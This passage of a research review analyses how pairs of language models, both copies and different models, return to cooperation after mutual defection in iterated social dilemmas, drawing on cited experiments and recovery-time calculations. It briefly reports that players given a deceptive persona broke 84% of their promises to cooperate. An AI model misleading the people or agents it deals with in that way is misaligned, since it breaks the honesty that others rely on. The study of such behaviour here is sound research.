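If one copy cooperates while the other is still defecting, the two leave mutual defection only if both cooperate in the next round. Two tit-for-tat copies don't, because each repeats the other's last move. If an error makes one of them cooperate, they start taking turns exploiting each other. Two grim-trigger copies both go back to defecting. Two win-stay lose-shift copies don't need one to cooperate first, because both cooperate after any round of mutual defection.

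Cooperating alone also costs points. Suppose one copy cooperates for two rounds and goes back to defecting if the other hasn't joined it by the second. It loses 1 point in the first round. If the other copy joins it, both earn 3 points instead of 1 from the second round on, and if not, the lone cooperator loses another point. Let *r* be the probability that the other copy joins and δ the probability of another round. The attempt pays on average if

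2*r*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + δ(1 − *r*).

*r* has to be at least 32% when δ is 0.7, while 1% is enough when δ is 0.99. But each copy does better if the other cooperates first, because defecting against a lone cooperator earns 5 points.

### Gemma 3 12B with and without messages

Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured how often Gemma 3 12B returns to cooperation after mutual defection in 30-round games where they reversed 10% of moves. They gave each player one of three personas. The neutral persona had no extra instructions, the benevolent one cared about the opponent's payoff, and the deceptive one was allowed to mislead. Each pairing of personas played 15 games without messages and 15 in which each player could send one sentence per round.

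In the silent game that began to break down with a probing defection, there were several times when one copy alone went back to cooperating. Each attempt failed because the other copy was retaliating at the time. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compare the two copies to machines that have fallen out of step.

In a game with messages, two neutral copies both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18 and mostly kept cooperating until the end. The message made it easier for them to return to cooperation together because it gave both the same round in which to switch.

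These two games are examples and don't show how often either outcome occurs. Across the experiment, neutral players cooperated after mutual defection with probability 0.09 in silence (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.22 with messages (0.18 to 0.27). If two copies act independently at these rates, the chances in each round are as follows.

| After mutual defection | Silent | With messages |
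|---|---|---|
| Both copies cooperate | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Exactly one cooperates | 16% | 34% |
| At least one cooperates | 17% | 39% |

Exchanging messages makes each copy about two and a half times as likely to return to cooperation. The probability that both return in the same round is the square of the individual probability, so it rises about sixfold. If the copies could leave mutual defection only by returning together, they would wait about 123 rounds on average without messages, which is four times the length of the game, and about 21 rounds with them.

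The copies may not act independently when they can exchange messages. If both always acted on the same invitation to cooperate, they could return to cooperation together as often as each does individually, at a rate of 22%. Such invitations were usually reliable between neutral players, who broke only 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, whereas players with the deceptive persona broke 84%.

The rates probably count the moves the model intended, before any random reversals. If so, reversals would raise the share of cooperative moves after mutual defection from 9% to 17% without messages and from 22% to 28% with them. Without messages, about half of these cooperative moves would be accidents, and the other copy could not tell them from deliberate ones.

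Without messages, a single cooperative move was also unlikely to get the other copy to cooperate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared the players' intended moves with a library of known strategies. Neutral players without messages most resembled harsh variants of tit-for-tat, which keep defecting for two or three rounds after the opponent's last defection. A lone cooperator would therefore have to cooperate two or three times in a row before a copy with such a strategy joined it. With messages, neutral players resembled more forgiving variants, including Omega tit-for-tat, which has a rule for breaking out of alternating retaliation.

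The prompts warned that players sometimes make unintended moves. A similar hint had made GPT-4 more forgiving, but Gemma 3 12B's silent neutral players remained unforgiving.

### Whose decisions the rates describe

Tirapongprasert and colleagues report the two rates for the neutral persona without restricting them to games between two neutral players, so the rates probably include decisions made against benevolent and deceptive opponents. These opponents were the same model with different prompts, so games against them weren't self-play in the sense used here.

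The average payoffs indicate how much this could matter. Two neutral players earned a combined 4.66 points a round, while a neutral and a deceptive player earned a combined 3.24. A pair gets 2 points for mutual defection, 5 when only one player defects and 6 for mutual cooperation, so mutual defection must have made up 11% to 34% of rounds in the first pairing and 59% to 69% in the second. The paper doesn't state whether these payoffs come from games with messages. If the rates do pool all partners, fewer than half of the decisions behind them came from games between two neutral copies.

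A neutral player has good reason to be less forgiving towards a deceptive partner, so the true rates for two neutral copies may be higher. Squaring an average can also underestimate how often both copies return together. If both return with probability 0.18 in half of all situations and never in the other half, the average is still 0.09, but the chance of a joint return is 1.6%, not the 0.8% obtained by squaring the average. The figures in the table are best read as rough estimates of the effect messages can have, rather than measurements of self-play.

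### Apologies between copies of newer models

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested pairs of copies of four models: GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told both copies how the previous round had ended and let each decide whether to apologise. Each copy then learned what the other had decided and chose one more move. In some trials, the prompt also described an earlier round. Points counted as penalties. There were 510 trials for each model and outcome.

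The table shows how often each copy cooperated when Agent 1 had apologised. In the split round, Agent 1 was the copy that had defected.

| Model | After mutual defection: Agent 1 | After mutual defection: Agent 2 | After a split: defector | After a split: exploited copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 87% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 99% | 46% |
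| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 50% | 48% | 21% |

Copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro left mutual defection together in at least 99% of trials. They were much less likely to both cooperate after a split, which is the result when only one copy returns to cooperation. The copy that had defected nearly always cooperated next, but the copy that had cooperated alone often retaliated. Those two rates imply that both cooperated in 62% to 66% of these trials for GPT-5.5 and in 45% or 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

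It isn't clear how much the apologies contributed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after mutual defection, so there are too few trials without an apology to compare. Pal and colleagues also collected one-round answers without any messages, and in those an earlier model, GPT-5, cooperated every time after mutual defection.

Of the other two models, one cooperated more after mutual defection when it apologised, and the other cooperated less. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 79% of the time with an apology and 51% without one, while Mistral Large 3 cooperated 49% of the time with an apology and 94% without one. The models chose whether to apologise, so the apology itself may not have caused either difference. In the 30 trials where Mistral Large 3 had been exploited and the prompt described only that round, both copies apologised and then both defected.

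In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let a copy that apologised take over some of the other's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro offered this compensation after a one-sided defection, but not when Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3 did.

All of these trials stopped after one move, and the copies never had a long record of mutual defection to overcome.

### How much history the copies can see

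*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer games between copies. The seven models were Mistral 7B, Llama 4 Scout 17B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each played four social dilemmas three times at each of nine history lengths, for up to 500 rounds per game. The prompt showed between 0 and 80 of the latest rounds and stated a 99% chance of another round. The models reasoned before choosing, and the actions had neutral names.

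Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it declined for only two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B. The table shows their cooperation rates in that game and Gemma 3 12B's rates in the Trust Game.

| Visible rounds | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 12% | 21% |
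| Mistral 7B, prisoner's dilemma | 97% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Trust Game | 51% | 45% | 32% | 20% | 12% | 10% |

The other five models cooperated in at least 99.9% of prisoner's dilemma moves whenever they could see at least one past round. Their copies had almost no defections to recover from, so these games don't test whether they could leave mutual defection. Copies of Gemma 3 12B, one of the five, cooperated throughout this experiment, which reversed no moves, but could get stuck in mutual defection in another experiment that reversed 10% of moves. The two experiments also used different prompts, so the reversals may not be the only cause of the difference.

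An average cooperation rate doesn't show whether copies fell into mutual defection sooner or had more trouble leaving it. GPT-OSS-20B's payoffs give some indication. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 200 points and mutual defection 100. With 80 visible rounds, its copies averaged 114 points over the whole game, but 134 when early rounds had more weight. The same pattern appears at every history length from 5 rounds up. So the copies cooperated mainly near the start, and cooperation mostly didn't come back.

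Removing the history altogether doesn't help. With no visible rounds, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in only 2.7% of prisoner's dilemma moves. A player needs to see at least one round to respond to the other player's moves.

### Why a long record can hold both copies in place

After a long run of mutual defection, one cooperative move changes half of a record that covers the last two rounds, but only 1/80 of one that covers the last 80. The old defections also take 80 rounds to disappear from the longer record. If a model judges its opponent by the overall pattern in that record, a single cooperative move barely changes its judgement.

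Gemma 3 12B's reasoning in the Trust Game fits this account. In round 3, with two rounds visible, one copy decided to cooperate to break the pattern of defection, even though the other might defect again. In round 256, with 80 rounds visible, a copy concluded, "No change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior." Two copies can lead each other to this conclusion, because each sees a history of the other's steady defection and both respond to it with the same policy.

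Liu and colleagues tested whether the cause was the length of the record or its content. They kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones of mutual cooperation. They used the Trust Game, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 10 points and mutual defection earns each 4. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the payoffs depend on each player's role. The table shows the cooperation rate for each mixture of real and invented rounds, and for a record of only two real rounds.

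| Model | 2 real rounds only | 2 real, 78 invented | 10 real, 70 invented | 40 real, 40 invented | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 84% | 46% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 36% | 26% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 97% | 66% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 45% | 88% | 71% | 12% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 45% | 33% | 29% | 35% |

Length alone can't explain these results, because the last four columns all have records of 80 rounds. All five models also cooperated more when the record included 78 invented rounds of cooperation than when it held only the two real rounds. The models thus tend to continue whatever pattern fills the record, though the effect was small for Mistral 7B.

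Liu and colleagues also paired a copy that saw 2 rounds of the Trust Game with one that saw 80. For Llama 4 Scout 17B, the copy with the short record cooperated in 32.3% of rounds and the other in 4.2%, so the other copy must have defected in at least 87% of the rounds in which the first cooperated. The corresponding minimum was 76% for GPT-OSS-20B, 60% for Llama 3.3 70B, 53% for Gemma 3 12B and 25% for Mistral 7B. Giving one copy a short record made it more willing to cooperate alone, but the other copy seldom cooperated in the same round.

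Reasoning sometimes made a long record more damaging to cooperation. With 80 visible rounds of the Trust Game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 6.9% of moves when it reasoned first and in all of them when it didn't. But Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 9.5% of moves with reasoning and only 0.1% without, so answering immediately doesn't always help.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the style of reasoning matters by training Mistral 7B on examples that emphasised future benefits. All the examples came from a public goods game, yet when 80 rounds were visible, cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game. However, 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more.

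An older result suggests the opposite. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that Llama 2 began to defect consistently within about 10 rounds. It kept defecting until round 100 when it could see only the latest 10 rounds, but returned to complete cooperation after round 50 when it could see the full history. The length of the visible history made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that Llama 2 preferred positive words and made poor use of long prompts. If so, its return to cooperation may have had little to do with its opponent's behaviour.

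### A concession between copies, and a scripted apology

One copy can end mutual defection by returning to cooperation alone, if the other responds soon enough. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, observed this between two copies of Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, where two firms choose how much to produce. If the firms produce *x* and *y*, the first earns *x*(15 − *x* − *y*). In the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, they earn about 28.1 each, the highest profit they can both earn equally.

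Both copies started with an output of 5. In round 2, one copy cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5. The first copy then went down to 3.75, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75.

The first concession lowered that copy's profit only from 25 to 24. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates alone loses the entire point it would have earned from mutual defection. A game with intermediate moves therefore lets a copy test the other's response at much less risk.

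Yao and colleagues then disturbed this cooperation by controlling one player's output. In round 6 they set it to 5.625, the most profitable response to an opponent producing 3.75, which they called a betrayal. The Gemini Pro agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7 they set the controlled player's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, which they called an apology, and the agent returned to 3.75. The apology was an unusually strong signal because the controlled player gave up more than cooperation required, a move with no equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma.

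The published test is a single run, and the agent may also have been following instructions. Yao and colleagues wrote a sample prompt for cooperative play in a different game, and it includes instructions to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one.

Even many runs of this kind would test only whether the agent accepts an apology, not whether it would offer one. The experimenters scripted the defector's apology, whereas a second copy would apologise only if the policy it shares with the agent led it to. A copy might instead have retaliated in turn, as the silent Gemma 3 12B copies did. If a model accepts an apology 90% of the time but offers one only 10% of the time, recovery would look 90% likely with a scripted apology but would happen in about 9% of cases between two copies, assuming the two decisions are independent.

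A scripted opponent can also make recovery look harder than it is. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. In some games, they shortened the record of play from round 14 or deleted the opponent's defections from it. Cooperation averaged 25.6% before round 14 and 20.1% from then on, and it declined similarly in games whose records were left unchanged.

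The program kept defecting, so every attempt to return to cooperation failed and added another defection to the record. In some prompts, the models' own written reflections remained after the deletions. Cooperation fell by 8.3 percentage points with these reflections and by 2.7 without them. Monoli and colleagues show that editing the record doesn't make these models cooperate with an opponent that always defects. With a second copy as the opponent, the same edit could lead both players to try cooperation, and either could then respond to the other's attempt.

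## Do pairs of different models follow other paths?

Two different models can share a symmetric history as easily as two copies can, because the record lists the moves but not which model made them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their four different models with one another in the same 50-round games with one-word answers. They ran ten games for each of the twelve ordered pairings, so each pair played in both seat orders.

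Pairs drawn from Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated on all 6,000 moves of their 60 games, just as copies of these models did. But whenever Llama-3-8B played, the pair fell into mutual defection. The distance from equilibrium averaged 0.07 with Llama-3-70B or Qwen2.5-72B as the partner and 0.09 with Qwen2.5-32B, whichever seat Llama-3-8B occupied.

Unlike self-play, these games also show how the larger models respond to defection. If a larger model cooperates in a share *y* of the rounds, the distance is at least √2 × *y*. At a distance of 0.07, it can have cooperated at most two or three times in 50 rounds, and at 0.09, at most about three times. Win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver would cooperate every other round against a steady defector, giving a distance of at least 0.7. Tit-for-tat would cooperate in the first round and once more after each cooperative move by Llama-3-8B.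 If Llama-3-8B cooperated once per game, as it did with its copy, tit-for-tat would give a distance of about 0.06.

So the larger models behaved more like tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and copies using either strategy don't return to mutual cooperation after a single defection. But a model may respond differently to one defection after a long cooperative run than to an opponent that defects from the start.

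Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call defection "contagious" because one defecting player was enough to end the other's cooperation. But all their games had two players, so the results don't show defection spreading from one pair to the next. Step-by-step reasoning weakened both patterns, and the results then varied widely between games.

Different models can also synchronize their moves without settling on one. In matching pennies, pairs of different larger models alternated between the two choices at nearly the same rhythm, as copies of the same model did. This heavily favoured Player A, who gained up to 64 points over 50 rounds.

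### The less reliable partner matters most

Suppose model A cooperates with probability *q*₁ after mutual cooperation, and model B with probability *q*₂. The pair stays in mutual cooperation with probability *q*₁*q*₂, which lies between *q*₁² for two copies of A and *q*₂² for two copies of B. The average length of a cooperative run also lies between those for the two self-pairings, but it is usually much closer to the average for two copies of the model less likely to keep cooperating.

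| Pair | Chance of staying in mutual cooperation | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies with *q* = 0.999 | 99.8% | 500 rounds |
| Two copies with *q* = 0.95 | 90.3% | 10 rounds |
| One model of each kind | 94.9% | 20 rounds |

Replacing one copy of the reliable model with the less reliable one shortens the average run from 500 rounds to 20. Replacing the second copy as well only shortens it to 10.

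Different models can also end up in a pattern where one nearly always cooperates and the other nearly always defects. If the models cooperate with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the chance of a split round, in which only one cooperates, is *q*₁(1 − *q*₂) + (1 − *q*₁)*q*₂. In this pattern it approaches 1. For copies with a symmetric history and equivalent prompts it never exceeds one half, because *q*₁ = *q*₂.

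### Sixteen models playing each other

Affonso tests many more pairings. Sixteen models, most of them smaller, each played every other model and a copy of themselves five times in each of 38 games, and also played fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed strategies, once per strategy in each game. Their results can suggest how two copies of a larger model would play each other, but they include no such games.

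For most of the sixteen models, cooperation with a copy was roughly the upper limit on average cooperation with other models. The prompts don't identify the opponent, and ordinary reciprocity can produce this result without any preference for copies. Suppose one model follows grim trigger and another always defects. In a ten-round game, the grim-trigger model cooperates in all ten rounds with its copy but only in the first round with the defector. The defector never cooperates. Neither model cooperates more with the other than with its copy, even though neither treats copies specially.

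The limit doesn't hold for every strategy. A player that defects in the first round and then follows tit-for-tat never cooperates with its copy. If its opponent uses ordinary tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, so each cooperates in half the rounds.

The variation between games also differed by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 39.0 percentage points between games. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 49 points, so many of its games must have been mostly cooperation or mostly defection. Ministral 14B had a similar average of 37.5% but a standard deviation of only 18.6 points, so it must have mixed its moves within games much more often. These figures cover ten kinds of cooperation game and all opponents, so they describe a model's general tendency rather than its games with a copy of itself.

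### How often each model forgives

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated in the round after its opponent cooperated or defected. The forgiveness rate is how often it cooperated after a defection, and the retaliation rate is 100% minus the forgiveness rate. The first sixteen models in the table played against other models, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. The last nine, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 down, played only against fixed strategies.

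| Model | Cooperation after cooperation | Forgiveness | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.8% | 8.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Thinking) | 50.1% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
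| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.0% | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Thinking) | 67.9% | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
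| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4% | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A high retaliation rate doesn't always mean that a model is responding to the defection. GPT-5 Nano defected 99% of the time after a defection, but also 98% of the time after cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, usually cooperated with a cooperative opponent but almost never cooperated after a defection, which resembles grim trigger.

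The rates don't account for the model's own last move, so they combine its responses to being exploited and to mutual defection. They also combine four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with six other games, which can hide how a model plays any one of them. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated, and Affonso concludes that it rewards defection. But when Pal and colleagues asked the same model about the prisoner's dilemma alone, it cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. The difference could come from the other games or from the prompts.

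### Does a little forgiveness prevent lock-in?

Affonso argues that forgiving 4% to 9% of defections is enough to prevent "permanent lock-in to mutual defection" after a single defection. In an endless game, any forgiveness above zero would eventually end a run of mutual defection, but these games lasted ten rounds. Suppose a defection in round 2 leads to mutual defection in round 3, and each of two copies then forgives independently at a fixed rate over the remaining seven rounds.

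| Forgiveness rate | Average wait until either copy cooperates | Chance that neither does in seven rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 167 rounds | 96% |
| 1.5% | 34 rounds | 81% |
| 4.5% | 11 rounds | 52% |
| 9% | 6 rounds | 27% |

At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5%, two copies would therefore defect until the end of the game more than half the time. The claim also doesn't hold for GPT-4.1, which Affonso includes in the forgiving group. Its rate of 1.5% is low enough to meet the paper's definition of a "grudge-holder", a model that reciprocates cooperation but forgives less than 3% of defections.

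A cooperative move by one copy also rarely leads straight to mutual cooperation. If Claude Opus 4.6 responds only to its opponent's last move, it cooperates with probability 0.928 after its opponent cooperates and 0.045 after its opponent defects. After a round in which only one copy cooperates, both therefore cooperate in the next round only 4% of the time, and they swap roles 89% of the time. The copies usually go from mutual defection to taking turns exploiting each other.

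With these two probabilities, the three-state chain takes an average of 41 rounds to return to mutual cooperation after a single defection. If that defection comes in round 2 of ten, two copies recover before the end about 24% of the time.

This calculation is a substitute for games between copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which Affonso didn't run. The model cooperated after 8 of 179 defections, so the 95% interval for its forgiveness rate runs from about 2% to 9%. Many of those defections came from opponents such as the one that always defects, so the rate may understate how often the model would forgive a single defection by a cooperative partner.

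### When both players know the last round

Pal and colleagues had each of their five models play one game against every other model and one against a copy of itself, for 15 games in each of two conditions. When the models were told the game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated throughout. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, always in round 10.

| Players | Round 10 | Total points |
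|---|---|---|
| Neither is GPT-5 | Both cooperate | 30 and 30 |
| GPT-5 and another model | GPT-5 defects alone | 32 and 27 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | Both defect | 28 and 28 |

In every game, the two players had made the same moves as each other through round 9, whether or not they were copies. When GPT-5 and a different model then chose different moves in round 10, it was therefore because their policies differed. When GPT-5 played a copy of itself, both switched to defecting, and each scored 4 points less than GPT-5 did when it alone defected against another model.

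The other models' cooperation in round 10 is harder to explain. When Pal and colleagues described a game with only one round, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 8 of 50 and Llama 3.3 70B in all 50. So Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defected when there was no history, but cooperated in the last round after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. They may have been continuing the established pattern, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

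Several newer models defect in an announced last round. The table gives cooperation rates from Affonso's ten-round games against fixed strategies.

| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 0% |

If the models played the same way in these games, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would end by both defecting, even after nine cooperative rounds. A game between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 would probably end with one model defecting and the other cooperating.

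The Claude models' cooperation rates near 57% in the last round may not apply to games between copies of the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round but in only 70.8% of second rounds. At least three of the thirteen fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma open with defection, so much of that drop was probably retaliation. Two copies that open with cooperation would not give each other that reason to defect.

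### One defection between two different strategies

Cooperative games between different models, like those between copies, don't show what happens after an error. Mixed pairs of memory-one strategies can be traced the same way as copies. Each row below starts with one player defecting by mistake after mutual cooperation, and lists the first-named strategy's move first.

| Strategies | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Recovery |
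|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiver, win-stay lose-shift | C/D | D/D | C/C | C/C | 2 rounds |
| Forgiver, win-stay lose-shift | D/C | C/D | D/D | C/C | 3 rounds |
| Forgiver, grim trigger | C/D | D/D | C/D | D/D | Never |
| Forgiver, tit-for-tat | C/D | D/C | C/D | D/C | Never |
| Win-stay lose-shift, grim trigger | C/D | D/D | C/D | D/D | Never |
| Win-stay lose-shift, tit-for-tat | C/D | D/C | D/D | C/D | Never |
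| Grim trigger, tit-for-tat | C/D | D/C | D/D | D/D | Never |

Win-stay lose-shift breaks the cycle that traps two copies of Forgiver. If it defects by mistake while Forgiver cooperates, it defects again in the next round, when Forgiver retaliates. Both strategies cooperate after mutual defection, so cooperation resumes. If Forgiver makes the mistake instead, the players first swap roles, which adds one round.

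Forgiver does worse against grim trigger than against a copy of itself. It cooperates after every round of mutual defection, while grim trigger keeps defecting. Forgiver therefore alternates between 0 points and 1 point, an average of 0.5 per round, compared with 2.5 when two copies take turns exploiting each other. Grim trigger alternates between 5 points and 1 point, an average of 3, so in the long run it earns as much as it would from mutual cooperation.

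Win-stay lose-shift also does worse in some mixed pairings. After a single defection, it returns to mutual cooperation in two rounds when paired with its copy, but never when paired with tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

The same method covers all eight deterministic memory-one strategies that continue mutual cooperation. They form 28 mixed pairs, and either player can make the error, which gives 56 cases. The pair recovers in 23 of them, or 41%. When a strategy plays a copy of itself, the pair recovers for three of the eight strategies, or 38%. Pairing different strategies can therefore help or harm recovery, depending on the two strategies, but makes little difference on average if all eight are equally common.

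### Mixed pairs of five real models

Recovery times for mixed pairs of models can also be calculated from the answers that Pal and colleagues collected about the previous round. In the table, each row is the model that defected and each column is the model it exploited. The entries show the average number of rounds to recovery, and the diagonal repeats the figures for copies.

| Defector | Claude Sonnet 4 exploited | Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited | GPT-5 exploited | Llama 3.3 70B exploited |
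|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 never recovers with a copy of itself but does with each of the three other models in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovers about twice as fast with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 as with a copy. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B recover fastest with their own copies.

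The table omits GPT-4o, whose answers match grim trigger, because it never recovers with any of the five models. After a single defection, GPT-4o would exploit Claude Sonnet 4, whose answers match Forgiver, every other round.

Showing the models two past rounds changes some of these results. Claude Sonnet 4 would then offer cooperation to GPT-4o only about every third round. Claude and Llama 3.3 70B would recover faster, in 2 rounds if Llama had defected and in 2.8 on average if Claude had. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 playing each other still never recover, so a different partner still helps in at least this case.

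These predictions come from separate answers, and the full ten-round games contained no early defection that could test them. The separate answers also differ somewhat from the full games. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with cooperation in 82% of its separate answers but in all 12 of its opening moves in full games. At a constant rate of 82%, that would happen only about 9% of the time, so the different wording in the full games may have made the model more cooperative.

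Pal and colleagues also calculated the results of tournaments between the models' strategies, one for each of 15 versions of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 came first in 12 of them, and in 11 when games against copies didn't count. Its poor recovery from errors with a copy didn't lower its score because the calculations included no errors, so two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated throughout. Occasional errors would have reduced its score against its copy and against GPT-4o.

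### Forgiveness in a mixed population

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, observed older and smaller models in games where defections did occur. One tournament began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four copies of a program that infers its opponent's strategy, and four random players. Every player played every other player, including copies of the same model. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after each round and a limit of 30 rounds.

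The table gives the models' cooperation rates after each kind of setback. The last column gives how long two copies would take to recover from one defection, estimated by applying the three-state chain to those rates.

| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting the other player | After mutual defection | Recovery between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3 rounds |
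| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 rounds |

At these rates, Claude 3 Haiku paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash would need 12 or 13 rounds to recover, which is between the times the two models need when each plays a copy of itself. Games lasted about nine rounds on average, so many would end before the pair recovered.

The rates combine all opponents, few of which were copies. In the first phase of the tournament, each player had 3 copies of itself among its 19 opponents. The rates also depended on the mix of opponents. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated only 16% of the time when most of its opponents were fixed strategies, compared with 47% in this tournament. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 3% and 9%. The chance that a game would end after each round was the same in both tournaments.

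Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini recognised more sophisticated opponents and adapted to them. A simpler explanation is that these opponents cooperated more often, so a typical defection came after more cooperation. The models received the whole history, up to 20 rounds, so they could have responded to more than the last move.

Forgiveness wasn't clearly a disadvantage in this tournament. After each phase, higher-scoring strategies could gain copies while the others lost them. Claude 3 Haiku grew from four copies to five and Gemini 2.5 Flash to six, while GPT-4o mini fell to three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran the tournament only once, so these small differences may be due to chance.

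The paper ranks the models by company, with Anthropic's as the most forgiving, but it compared only one model from each. The order doesn't hold for Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model that Affonso tested. It forgave 5.1% of defections, less than GPT-4o Mini (18.3%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (11.1%). The two studies used different games and opponents, but a company's name is still a poor guide to how its next model will respond to defection.

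In another tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros raised the chance of the game ending after each round to 75%. GPT-4o mini then cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2.2%. At those rates, copies of GPT-4o mini would nearly always cooperate with each other, and copies of Gemini would nearly always defect. In a mixed pair, GPT-4o mini would usually cooperate in the first round while Gemini defected. This pattern probably wouldn't have lasted in a longer game, because GPT-4o mini retaliated in five of the six cases where an opponent had exploited it and the game continued.

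### When the partner changes during the game

All the pairings above keep the same two players together for a whole game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to support cooperation among six language models, which played one another in every combination. All six defected in single-round social dilemmas. Repeating the game with the same partner could lead to cooperation, but it "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary".

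In the paper's description of its methods, varying co-players means that a player meets a new partner each round. The result therefore probably concerns the effect of changing partners during play, not whether different models cooperate less than copies. Changing partners could disrupt cooperation even if every player were a copy of the same model.
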